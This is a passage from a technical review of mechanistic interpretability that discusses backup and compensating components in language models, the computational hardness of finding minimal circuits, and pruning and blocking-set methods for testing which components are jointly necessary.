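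Anti-erasure hides a component's direct effect, but it does not make $P$ and $N$ jointly necessary. Ablating both leaves a contribution of 0, the same as ablating $P$ alone, so a joint test would find no further damage. The single-removal test would give a change of $0.3x$ for $P$, which is what the model loses without $P$. Removing a true backup after the main component, by contrast, does further damage. Evidence of self-repair therefore does not necessarily show that the single-removal test has failed.

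Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether components respond to damage at all. They argue that the compensating components already oppose the main one in the intact model, and that an ablation only releases this opposition. A knockout cannot test this because it gives only two measurements, one before and one after. A component that switches on when another fails could produce the same two numbers as one that responds in proportion to the damage.

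Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the damage by degrees. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) and asked each whether simple factual statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons gradually from their normal value towards their value on the partner statement, and expressed the position as a dose $\lambda$, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint between the two statements and −1 after a complete swap. At each dose they measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the verdict, and found that this followed a straight line:

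$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit helps more as the core's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the values at two intermediate doses well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the units they checked, much less than the upper figure from Rushing and Nanda, although the two studies measured different things.

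The formula also shows how a component that normally lowers the score can serve as a backup. Suppose $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1$. The unit contributes −0.5 in the intact model, so removing it would improve the score. At the midpoint, where the core no longer distinguishes true from false, the unit contributes +0.5, so removing it would lower the score. Head 10.7 reversed in this way when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers. A signed single-removal test would discard such a component as harmful, leaving the circuit with no protection against losing the core.

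Ahmad and colleagues extended the method to the indirect-object circuit. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that the backup heads were already influencing the output of the intact model, rather than becoming active only after other heads failed.

The evidence is good but narrow, because the main experiments cover one task and a single answer position. The researchers also chose the 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to other units may not hold more generally. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the intermediate doses confirm a smooth response but do not prove that it is exactly linear, and the response levels off beyond a complete swap. Even so, the fit is hard to reconcile with backups that stay inactive until damage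 passes a threshold. The strength of the coupling also tracked how closely the core's output weights aligned with the later unit's input weights, which suggests that researchers could identify likely backups before ablating anything.

### In-context learning

Groups of heads can also matter together without any of them being a backup. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models learn a labelling rule from examples in a prompt. A typical prompt pairs pleasant sentences with one invented word and unpleasant sentences with another, then asks for the label of a new sentence. Their score is the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B and ran checks in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

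They describe about ninety "readers" and 24 "brakes". The readers are heads that look back to examples of the same class as the new sentence and copy their labels. The brakes are heads that push against the most recent label. They chose each group on one set of prompts and tested it on another, alongside random heads from the same layers.

| Heads knocked out | Change in margin | Same number of random heads |
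|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| Qwen, 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| Llama, 20 readers | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| Llama, 24 brakes | +1.90 | +0.12 |

The margin for intact prompts of this kind in Qwen was 0.68, so losing the twenty readers removed roughly all of it. Losing the most important single reader lowered the margin by only 0.09. A threshold of 0.1, about 15% of the margin, would therefore discard every reader in the circuit. Gao and Gao state that no single reader or brake is necessary in the intact network.

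The joint loss of 0.74 for Qwen's readers looks like an accumulation of small effects rather than redundancy. It averages 0.037 per head, well within the range of the individual effects, so it can be explained without assuming that the heads compensate for one another. Gao and Gao reach a similar view by calculating how much each head could add directly to the answer. No head wrote more than 0.2, so a change of 1.3 in the margin needs at least four heads, and 14 heads actually supplied half of it.

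The readers are not interchangeable either. Gao and Gao knocked out seventeen of the twenty, which lowered the margin by 0.89 on prompts with one kind of label and by 0.50 on prompts with another. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced these losses only to 0.46 and 0.44, and multiplying it by eight made them worse. If the three had carried the same information as the others, amplifying them should have recovered more of the margin, so the seventeen apparently supply something that the three lack.

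Llama's brakes may be different. None of the 288 heads that Gao and Gao tested there changed the margin by more than 0.12 when removed alone, and 271 changed it by 0.03 or less. Even if the other 17 were all brakes with the maximum effect, the individual effects of the 24 brakes would add up to only about 2.25. Some of the 17 are not brakes, and most probably have less than the maximum effect, so the true sum is likely to be well below the 1.90 change from removing the brakes together. This suggests that the brakes partly compensate for each other, though the calculation is rough because the single and joint tests used different prompts.

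A group test can also miss an effect if it knocks out too few heads. About twenty heads record each example's class, and together the top twenty carry 64% to 92% of the effect. But knocking out six of them did no more damage than knocking out six random heads from the same layers, so a researcher who stopped at six would have concluded that these heads were irrelevant.

Gao and Gao did not run Wang and colleagues' test with context sets, so it is unknown which individual readers would pass. They report populations of heads rather than a minimal circuit, and did not try to find the smallest set of heads.

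### Redundant routes in a model built to be simple

A network designed to have clear, separate parts might have less redundancy. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Its neurons were much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same training performance. For each of 16 prompts, they searched for a small set of neurons that could produce the model's next word with all other neurons set to zero. They then set only the neurons in that small set to zero.

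In 15 cases, a circuit of at most 50 neurons retained at least 95% of the word's original probability. Results varied much more on the second test, as these five prompts show.

| Next word | Neurons in circuit | Probability retained by the circuit alone | Probability retained without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 | 96% | 90.5% |
| treasure | 12 | 95% | 60.6% |
| read | 10 | 96% | 59.6% |
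| tall | 8 | 95% | 53.4% |
| cry | 15 | 99% | 0.9% |

Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror" after a sentence about a girl brushing her hair, but the model predicts it nearly as well without them. Korznikov and colleagues infer that separate pathways support the same word. When they expanded the circuit to 20 neurons and removed it, 62.5% of the probability remained, and removing circuits of up to 50 neurons never brought the figure down to 20%. The same was true of "read". By contrast, the 15 neurons for "cry" are both sufficient and necessary as a group.

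However, probability understates the effect of removing the three neurons on the "mirror" prompt. The word's probability falls from 99.9% to about 90%, but its log-odds fall from about 6.9 to 2.2. Some of the apparent redundancy therefore comes from the choice of score, but not all of it, because a probability of 90% in competition with every other word means that the remaining neurons can still find the answer. The results for "read" are less open to this objection, since the probability began at 88.8% and ended at about 53%.

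Li and Subramani also found circuits whose removal had surprisingly little effect, in larger models and on ordinary tasks. Their necessity score is how much more accuracy the model loses when a task's circuit is ablated than when the random control set is ablated, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The score was clearly positive for most tasks. It was low for Boolean logic, both for circuits made of heads and MLPs and for circuits made of individual neurons, and for the indirect-object task with circuits made of individual neurons.

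Redundancy could produce these low values, but the score is also low if ablating the random set does as much damage as ablating the circuit. For single neurons, there is a simpler possible explanation. Li and Subramani built each task's circuit from the neurons that recurred in at least half of the prompts, typically only about 4% of the neurons found for any one prompt. Ablating a circuit that omits most of the neurons each prompt uses may do little damage, whether or not the model has backups. This is less likely to explain the Boolean logic result for heads and MLPs, because those circuits changed little from prompt to prompt.

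### How common it is

Nobody has measured how often components are jointly necessary in language models. The case in GPT-2 small is the best documented, but it concerns one task in a model from 2019, and Wang and colleagues chose most of the context sets by hand. The closest result to a rate comes from the story model, where removing a sufficient circuit left more than half of the probability in 4 of 15 cases. But that model is tiny, the 15 prompts were written by hand, and the saturated score probably inflates the count.

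Indirect evidence suggests that the single-removal test misses a great deal. In *Circuit Condensation*, for example, the median share of individually important edges is zero, though this could reflect redundancy or many small contributions. Evidence from the in-context learning circuit, which has the most careful controls of the recent cases, points mainly to small contributions in Qwen, close to what Mueller expected.

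The published cases are also a biased sample, because researchers find a jointly necessary group only when they knock out the right components together. Wang and colleagues found the backups because they removed all three name movers, and would have seen nothing unusual if they had removed only one. However, few of these experiments show joint necessity in the strict sense, because after the one knockout that shows a group's removal is damaging, it takes many more to show that removing a smaller part of the group wouldn't do the same damage.

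Whether two heads are jointly necessary can change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracks two attention heads in Pythia-14M that help the model determine which meaning an ambiguous word has in a sentence. At training step 2,000, ablating both heads did much more damage than ablating either one. By the last checkpoints, ablating one of them did nearly as much damage as ablating both.

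## What can be guaranteed without trying every subset

Showing that a circuit contains no removable group of components can require knocking out every subset. A 26-head circuit has 325 pairs of heads, 2,600 triples and about 67 million subsets. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. Even at a thousand faithfulness tests a second, testing every subset would take about 19 hours for the circuit and about $7 \times 10^{32}$ years for all 144 heads. Any guarantee about a whole model therefore requires a method that skips nearly all of the subsets.

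### Problems with no fast general method

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out which questions about circuits a computer can answer quickly in general. They studied multilayer perceptrons, treated each neuron as a component, and called a circuit sufficient if it reproduces the model's output exactly. They asked each question both for a known input and for every possible input.

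A problem is tractable here if some method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network, such as its square or cube. An NP-hard problem has no such method unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems are also intractable if P ≠ NP, and $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are probably harder still.

| Problem | One input | Every input |
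|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Find one that is also subset-minimal | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit | Tractable | Open |
| Find at most $u$ neurons whose removal changes the model's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most $k$ neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
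| Decide whether the output survives every removal of up to $k$ neurons from a chosen set $H$ | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

The size limit matters in the first two rows. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether finding a subset-minimal circuit of any size is hard, so their proofs do not rule out a fast method for finding one.

Limiting the search to small circuits does not make it easy. A researcher can try every group of $k$ components, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small already form about 11 billion groups of six. An ideal method's running time could grow rapidly with $k$, but for any fixed $k$ it would grow only modestly with the size of the model. Adolfi and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP, no such method can find a sufficient circuit. The same holds if the network is shallow or has few inputs and outputs.

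Finding an approximate answer is also hard. No fast method always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit, and none can get arbitrarily close to its size in percentage terms. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of method that are allowed to fail occasionally. These results do not by themselves exclude a fast method that always finds a circuit within, for example, ten times the smallest size.

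The last problem in the table becomes tractable for a single input when $H$ is small, because trying every subset of $H$ takes at most $2^{|H|}$ tests, however large the model is. This is useful when a researcher already suspects a particular group. For the eleven later MLPs of GPT-2 small, 2,048 tests would show exactly which combinations the indirect-object task can lose. (For every possible input, the problem is known to be tractable if the network also has few input units.)

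### What the hardness results leave open

A worst-case hardness proof shows that no fast method works for every network, but the networks on which a method fails may look nothing like trained ones. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easy to find, although they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. That evidence is largely that existing search methods give incomplete or conflicting results, which could also be due to flaws in the methods.

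The proofs also require a circuit to match the output exactly, whereas researchers usually allow a tolerance. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that allowing approximate outputs might make some problems easier, but leave this for future work. The hardness results describe how the work grows as networks get larger, so we can infer little from them about any one case of fixed size. For example, it is feasible to search all 67 million subsets of a 26-head circuit.

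Because the problem is NP-complete, a researcher can translate it into a standard logical problem. Solvers for such problems often work well in practice despite poor worst-case performance. Finding a small circuit that is sufficient on every input belongs to a harder class, so this option is not available there.

Adolfi and colleagues also use their results to explain the mixed record of ACDC, which deletes one edge at a time. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the intractable problems in general. They suggest that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can reproduce the behaviour while containing many unnecessary parts. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding that about half of the greater-than circuit could be removed.

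### Binary search and greedy pruning

Hadad and colleagues analyse three ways of pruning a model that need far fewer tests than trying every subset. Each starts with the whole model and uses a fixed order of its $n$ components and a yes-or-no faithfulness test.

| Method | Tests | For 26 heads | For 144 heads | Guarantee for any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about $\log_2 n$ | 5 | 8 | Quasi-minimal |
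| One greedy pass | $n$ | 26 | 144 | Faithful |
| Repeated greedy passes | at most $n(n+1)/2$ | 351 | 10,440 | Locally minimal |

Binary search removes a block of components from the start of the order, beginning with half of them. If the remaining circuit is faithful, it tries a larger block, and if not, a smaller one. It stops when removing a block leaves a faithful circuit but also removing the next component does not. That next component is a breaking point, which is all that quasi-minimality requires. The method needs the model to pass the test with nothing removed and fail with everything removed.

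In the eight-head example, suppose a circuit is faithful if its score is within 0.15 of the full score of 3.12. Removing $h_1$ to $h_4$ fails, as does removing $h_1$ and $h_2$, but removing only $h_1$ passes. Binary search therefore returns the other seven heads after three tests. These tests show only that $h_2$ is a breaking point.

A greedy pass checks each component once, removing it permanently if the circuit is still faithful without it and keeping it otherwise. In the same example, the pass runs as follows.

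| Head tried | Score without it | Gap from 3.12 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 3.12 | 0 | Removed |
| $h_2$ | 1.12 | 2.00 | Kept |
| $h_3$ | 2.12 | 1.00 | Kept |
| $h_4$ | 3.08 | 0.04 | Removed |
| $h_5$ | 3.04 | 0.08 | Removed |
| $h_6$ | 3.00 | 0.12 | Removed |
| $h_7$ | 2.50 | 0.62 | Kept |
| $h_8$ | 3.50 | 0.38 | Kept |

The pass stops at $\{h_2, h_3, h_7, h_8\}$, which scores 3.00. The circuit $\{h_2, h_3\}$ also scores 3.00, so half of the heads in the result are unnecessary. The pass never reaches the smaller circuit because it would have to remove $h_7$ and $h_8$ together.

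Each test compares the circuit with the whole model, so small losses cannot add up unnoticed as they can in ACDC. The final circuit is certain to be faithful. It may not be locally minimal, though, because a component kept early in the pass can become removable after later deletions.

This happens in the example if the tolerance is 0.40 and the pass runs from $h_8$ down to $h_1$. Removing $h_8$ first raises the score by 0.50, so the pass keeps it. It also keeps $h_7$, removes the three small heads and $h_2$, and ends with $\{h_1, h_3, h_7, h_8\}$ at 3.00. On the second pass, removing $h_8$ gives 3.50, which is 0.38 above the full score and within the tolerance, so the pass removes it. Removing $h_7$ then brings the score back to 3.00. This leaves $\{h_1, h_3\}$, and a third pass confirms that neither head can be removed.

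Repeated greedy pruning continues until a whole pass removes nothing, which is the condition for local minimality. In the worst case, each pass removes only one component, which takes $n + (n-1) + \dots + 1$ tests. With the tolerance back at 0.15, repeating the passes removes nothing more, because each of the four remaining heads is necessary while the others are present. Testing all six pairs of these heads would show that $h_7$ and $h_8$ can be removed together, but testing pairs could still miss a larger group whose effects cancel only as a whole.

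### When one pass is enough

If the faithfulness test is monotone, one greedy pass always returns a subset-minimal circuit. Every locally minimal circuit is subset-minimal under such a test, so it is enough to show that the pass returns a locally minimal one. The pass keeps a component only if the current circuit is unfaithful without it. The final circuit without that component is a subset of that unfaithful circuit, so by monotonicity it is unfaithful too.

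Most practical tests are not monotone, because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it fail. In the eight-head example, $\{h_2, h_3\}$ passes with a score of 3.00, but adding $h_8$ lowers the score to 2.50, which fails. Adding $h_7$ instead raises it to 3.50, which also fails because the tolerance applies in both directions. Removing the upper limit would prevent the failure with $h_7$ but not the one with $h_8$.

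The same thing happens in a real model with the indirect-object circuit. With a tolerance of 10%, Wang and colleagues' naive circuit of 13 heads passes, but the 26-head circuit that contains it fails. A greedy pass on this task is therefore not guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit.

Hadad and colleagues describe a test that is monotone by construction. It considers every value that the excluded components take on inputs in some region, $Z'$, rather than a single ablation value. The circuit must match the model on every input in another region, $Z$, whichever of those values replace the excluded components. The test is monotone if $Z'$ contains $Z$ and if any combination of values that the components take on different inputs in $Z'$ also occurs on a single input in $Z'$.

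This holds because adding a component to a circuit replaces an imposed value with the one that the component computes. Under the two conditions, that value was already among the permitted replacements, so the smaller circuit has passed with it. In every test, the larger circuit therefore behaves identically to the smaller circuit in a test it has already passed.

A researcher can easily satisfy the condition on the regions, but a trained network is unlikely to satisfy the condition on combinations exactly. Two neurons that respond to the same stroke of a handwritten digit tend to rise and fall together, so one may never be high while the other is low. A stricter test could allow such combinations by drawing each component's replacement from a different input. The circuit would probably have to be larger, since it would have to keep working in states that the network never produces.

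### Blocking sets

A subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest faithful circuit. To find the smallest, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. Under a monotone test, one run is enough to check whether a set is blocking, because if the whole model is unfaithful without the set, every smaller circuit that lacks the set is unfaithful too.

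Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, which makes it a hitting set for the collection of blocking sets. Under a monotone test, every hitting set is also a faithful circuit. If a hitting set were unfaithful, the components outside it would form a blocking set, and the hitting set would contain none of them, which is a contradiction. A minimum hitting set, meaning one with the fewest members, is therefore a smallest faithful circuit.

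With only $h_1$ to $h_6$, the full score is still 3.12, and we keep the tolerance of 0.15. None of these heads lowers the score and none can push it above 3.12, so the test is monotone. Removing $h_3$ breaks faithfulness, as does removing $h_1$ and $h_2$ together. Removing the three small heads leaves 3.00, which passes. The minimal blocking sets are therefore $\{h_3\}$ and $\{h_1, h_2\}$, and the minimum hitting sets, which are the smallest circuits, are $\{h_1, h_3\}$ and $\{h_2, h_3\}$.

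The blocking sets show that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are jointly necessary in the model, which neither circuit shows on its own. Together, the blocking sets also contain every head that belongs to some subset-minimal circuit, here $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour can use any one of the blocking sets directly.

The method of Hadad and colleagues looks for blocking sets in order of size:

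1. Remove each single component from the whole model and list those whose removal breaks faithfulness.
2. Use a solver to find a minimum hitting set for the list, and test whether it is faithful.
3. If it is, stop. Otherwise, test larger sets, skipping any that contain a blocking set already on the list, and return to step 2.

An incomplete list of blocking sets still gives a lower bound on circuit size. A faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, so it cannot be smaller than the minimum hitting set for the list. If that hitting set is faithful, it is a smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues use a standard logic solver to find the minimum hitting set in step 2, which is an NP-hard problem.

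The size limit matters if the tolerance is lowered to 0.10. Removing any two of the small heads lowers the score by 0.08 and passes, but removing all three lowers it by 0.12 and fails, so $\{h_4, h_5, h_6\}$ becomes a third minimal blocking set. A search limited to pairs would miss this set and return $\{h_1, h_3\}$, which scores 3.00 and fails the stricter test. The researcher would know that a faithful circuit needs at least two heads, but not that it needs three. A search up to size three finds $\{h_1, h_3, h_4\}$, which scores 3.04 and passes.

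A search limited to sets of up to three components cannot find a jointly necessary set of four or more. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the score fell by only 5%, so that triple would not count as blocking at a tolerance of 15%. To find a set that does, the search would have to include the backup heads. Even when the method finds a smallest circuit, it may stop before it has listed every jointly necessary set.

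Without monotonicity, the lower bound can be wrong. With $h_7$ and $h_8$ back in the model and the tolerance at 0.15, removing either one alone breaks faithfulness, so the method lists $\{h_7\}$ and $\{h_8\}$ as blocking sets. The minimum hitting set then has four heads, such as $\{h_1, h_3, h_7, h_8\}$. This set passes the faithfulness test, so the method would report it as a smallest circuit, even though the two-head circuit $\{h_1, h_3\}$ is also faithful.

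### Experiments on small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tried their methods on four image-processing networks. They combined the search with a verifier, software that tries to prove a property for every input in a region instead of checking examples. They ran a greedy pass twice on each small batch of images, using zero ablation both times. One run tested faithfulness only on the images themselves, and the other required a proof that the circuit stays within the tolerance for all slightly altered versions of them.

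| Task | Components | Average size, images only | Share that also hold nearby | Average size, with proof | Time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

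The ordinary runs took less than a second and produced smaller circuits, but most of these circuits stopped matching the model somewhere in the surrounding region. On the digits, the circuits with a proof had, on average, about four neurons that the ordinary circuits lacked, and were missing fewer than one that the ordinary circuits had. A neuron can therefore look unnecessary on a few images but be needed for almost identical ones.

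The size of these circuits still depends on the choice of region, outputs and tolerance, which no proof can settle. On the digits, enlarging the region from a radius of 0.005 to 0.05 raised the average circuit size from 14.5 to 28.8 neurons. The main test measured only the correct digit's score. Requiring every digit's score to stay close, with a looser tolerance, gave circuits averaging 28.1 neurons.

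A separate experiment compared the search methods on the digit network for 50 single images. Each proof had to cover a region of inputs and a slightly larger region of replacement values. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which gives 6,579 candidate sets for 34 neurons. The paper gives the number of neurons as 31 in one place and 34 in another, but the layers add up to 34. Each proof was limited to 30 seconds and 14 ran in parallel, so checking all the sets for one image could take up to about four hours.

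Binary search was fastest but left the largest circuits. One greedy pass was slower and left smaller ones, and the blocking-set method took longest. No greedy circuit was smaller than the lower bound from the blocking sets, and in some runs the greedy circuit was exactly that size. Some of the hitting sets also passed the faithfulness test, and if that test was monotone, they are proven to be the smallest possible circuits for their images.

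The test may not have been monotone. The regions satisfied the first requirement for monotonicity, but the set-up took all the replacement values from one input at a time, which didn't ensure the second. The greedy circuits agreed with the lower bound, as they would under a monotone test, but this agreement doesn't prove that the test was monotone.

These proofs are far from feasible for language models. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, while GPT-2 small has about 124 million. Hadad and colleagues report that verifiers now work on moderately large image networks but that transformers remain a major challenge. Each proof also covers only inputs near one or a few images, whereas claims about language-model circuits usually concern a whole task.

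The pruning methods don't need a verifier. Repeated greedy passes return a locally minimal circuit under any yes-or-no test, including one based on an ordinary score averaged over prompts. For a circuit of 26 heads, the passes take at most 351 tests, plus up to 325 more to check the remaining pairs. Searching all sets of up to three among GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take about 498,000 tests, or six days at one per second, which is feasible. But without monotonicity, the size of the resulting hitting set would not be a reliable lower bound.

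### The order of removal

The order in which greedy pruning tries components can decide which ones it keeps, as with $h_1$ and $h_2$. Hadad and colleagues follow Conmy and colleagues in working from later layers to earlier ones. Within a layer, they go by index, which is unrelated to the components' functions.

The order in which components are tested can change the size of the circuit even when the test is monotone. Suppose that a model works if component $A$ works, or if $B$ and $C$ both work. In two of the six possible orders, $A$ is tested first, so the pass removes it and then has to keep $B$ and $C$. The other four orders leave only $A$, and both results are subset-minimal. The blocking-set method avoids this problem. Here the minimal blocking sets are $\{A, B\}$ and $\{A, C\}$, and the minimum hitting set is $\{A\}$.

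Changing the order in which nodes are tested doesn't always produce a smaller circuit. In the exclusive-or network of Hadad and colleagues, a search that removes one node at a time returns $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$ in all 720 orders. It removes only the idle node $v_6$, because removing any other single node breaks the output. To find $\{v_1\}$, the search has to start from a different faithful circuit, such as $\{v_1, v_6\}$.

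Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that small choices in how researchers reduce a circuit can lead to very different results that look equally plausible, and they call for shared guidelines for checking such claims. However, the minimality condition they describe is a single-removal test, in which removing any one component must make the circuit match the model less well. The circuit $\{h_2, h_3, h_7, h_8\}$ satisfies this condition even though it contains the cancelling pair, while $\{h_1, h_2, h_3\}$ fails because it includes a backup.

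A more thorough audit of greedy pruning could repeat the search with several removal orders and starting circuits. When two removals are tied, as with $h_1$ and $h_2$, it could follow both and record that either component can replace the other. Following every tie soon takes a lot of computation, since ten independent pairs of exact backups give 1,024 circuits of equal size. Listing the ten pairs would convey the same information.

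## Knocking out groups and measuring interactions

Testing groups of components can reveal joint removals that greedy pruning misses, but which jointly necessary sets it overlooks depends on how the researcher chooses the groups.

### Groups chosen by function

A natural group to knock out is a class of heads that seem to do the same job. The researcher knocks out the whole class, then restores one member at a time while the others stay out. This takes $m + 1$ tests for a class of $m$ heads. In the eight-head example, restoring either $h_1$ or $h_2$ after knocking out both brings back the full score. Most of the minimality scores that Wang and colleagues report are comparisons of this kind.

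The procedure can still miss heads within a class. Suppose a behaviour needs any two of three heads. Removing one head leaves the behaviour intact, because two remain. Knocking out all three and restoring one leaves it broken. Neither test shows an effect for any individual head, although the model needs the class. Only a test that starts with exactly one head missing reveals the dependence. For a class of ten heads, a researcher can test all 1,024 combinations, but testing within a class doesn't help if the heads that back each other up are in different classes.

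A researcher can also knock out a whole circuit and look for another. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) does this in four models, starting in each with the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness. It deletes that circuit's edges from the graph and runs the same gradient-based search on the rest. The resulting circuits had faithfulness near zero. The paper takes this as evidence that the original circuit was not one of many equivalent alternatives, but acknowledges that a backup could be spread over many more edges or appear only on different data.

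This test would also miss a backup that shares a part with the original circuit. In the eight-head example, suppose the search finds $\{h_1, h_3\}$. With both heads deleted, the rest of the model scores 2.12, or 68% of the full score. It fails an 85% test because every faithful circuit needs $h_3$. The researcher would conclude that there is no backup circuit, even though $h_2$ replaces $h_1$ perfectly.

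### Re-scoring the other heads

Deleting only part of a circuit makes it easier to find what replaces that part. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start from a known group $S$, such as the three name movers, and measure the effect of ablating every other head $u$ twice, once with $S$ present and once with $S$ removed. The head's score is the growth in the size of its effect:

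$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u).$$

Here $\delta_u$ is the change in the logits from ablating $u$ in the intact model, and $\delta_{u|S}$ is the change from ablating $u$ when $S$ is already ablated. The size $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability that the intact model gives it, averaged over prompts. Computing it doesn't require a correct answer for each prompt. An idle head has no effect in either condition, while a dormant backup has an effect only when $S$ is ablated.

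For GPT-2 small this takes 284 ablation settings: two for each of the 141 candidate heads, plus one with $S$ and one without. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's effect, $\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u$, equals the sum of its interactions of every order with members of $S$. Testing each candidate with each name mover separately would take 423 pairs and still omit the interactions among three or four heads. The sum doesn't show which members of $S$ are responsible for the change, though, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

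On the indirect-object task, the method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for single ablation in the intact model, but on average about eight of the 133 other heads still ranked above each backup. The benchmark also favours the method, because Wang and colleagues found the backups in a similar way. A measure close to theirs, the change in each head's direct contribution to the logits, ranked the backup higher 97.1% of the time.

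The result depends on removing the right group. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the output and their depth in the model. Conditioning on these sets gave an average of only 40%, which is worse than chance. The method therefore identifies backups only when their own primary heads are removed, and its user must already know which heads those are. In eight other models, circuits completed with the method's choices did better than those completed with random heads, but these models have no documented backups against which to check the choices.

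The score can also miss a head whose effect changes direction, as can happen with the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues described. If the effect reverses without growing, the head scores about 0. Checking the sign of each effect as well as its size would catch these heads.

### Greedy and random sets

If no one has identified a starting group, a search can assemble one. Wang and colleagues built sets $K$ from their 26-head circuit as follows:

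1. Start with $K$ empty.
2. Draw ten of the remaining heads at random.
3. Knock out each of the ten in turn, together with $K$, and add to $K$ the head that changes the circuit's score the most.
4. Repeat from step 2.

They ran the search ten times and kept the sets, including intermediate ones, for which the circuit and the model disagreed the most. Adding each head takes ten tests of the circuit, plus one of the model to calculate the incompleteness score. According to the main text, the search maximises this score, but the algorithm in the appendix chooses heads by their effect on the circuit alone. A search that maximised the score directly might find sets with higher scores, so 3.09 is a lower bound on the highest incompleteness score.

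The search found sets of four to seven heads, each mixing heads from different classes. One consists of a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous token heads. All four sets listed in the paper contain at least one induction head and at least one previous token head, which may be a clue to what the circuit lacks. Wang and colleagues could not interpret the sets. They also found that their circuit and the naive 13-head circuit had similarly large scores under this search, so it showed that both were incomplete but not which was better.

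Ten random sets and the seven classes had revealed no such gap. Ten random draws without a gap are weak evidence, because if a quarter of all subsets had one, ten draws would miss them all about 6% of the time. Uniform sampling also mostly picks sets of about half the circuit. With 26 heads, the average subset has 13 members, and only 1.4% of subsets have seven or fewer. Removing half of a circuit is likely to do so much damage that a more specific failure is hard to see. A better sample would draw the same number of sets at each size, starting with the small ones.

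Greedy search has the opposite weakness because it reaches exact backups last. Drawing candidates at random changes this only if the draws are very small. In the eight-head example, a draw of three always includes a head other than $h_1$ and $h_2$, which the search picks instead, while a first draw of two has a 1 in 28 chance of being $\{h_1, h_2\}$. Smaller draws make the search more random, which helps it find exact backups but wastes more steps on idle heads.

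### Cumulative removal

Another procedure takes less computation: it ranks the components once, then removes them cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, until the behaviour fails. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, applies it to individual predictions in a model trained on the GPT-2 small architecture. The 46,080 components are individual MLP neurons and attention-head channels. Oskin ranks each component by its direct contribution to the predicted token's logit, counting contributions against the token as negative.

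Removing up to 128 of the top components at the position of the prediction changed nearly every prediction, while removing the same number at random changed at most 5%. The shortest run of top components whose removal changed the prediction had a median length of 13. Oskin calls this run the required graph, but it isn't necessarily minimal, because the prediction might still change if some of the earlier components were put back. Some predictions didn't change no matter how long a run was removed.

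The ranking also overstates the damage. Removing the top 4, 16 or 64 components lowered the token's logit by only 42%, 50% and 47% of their summed contributions. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair by the remaining components. Some of it may come from the final normalisation, which affects every logit, so Oskin prefers to measure damage by the token's margin over the next most likely token, although these percentages use the raw logit.

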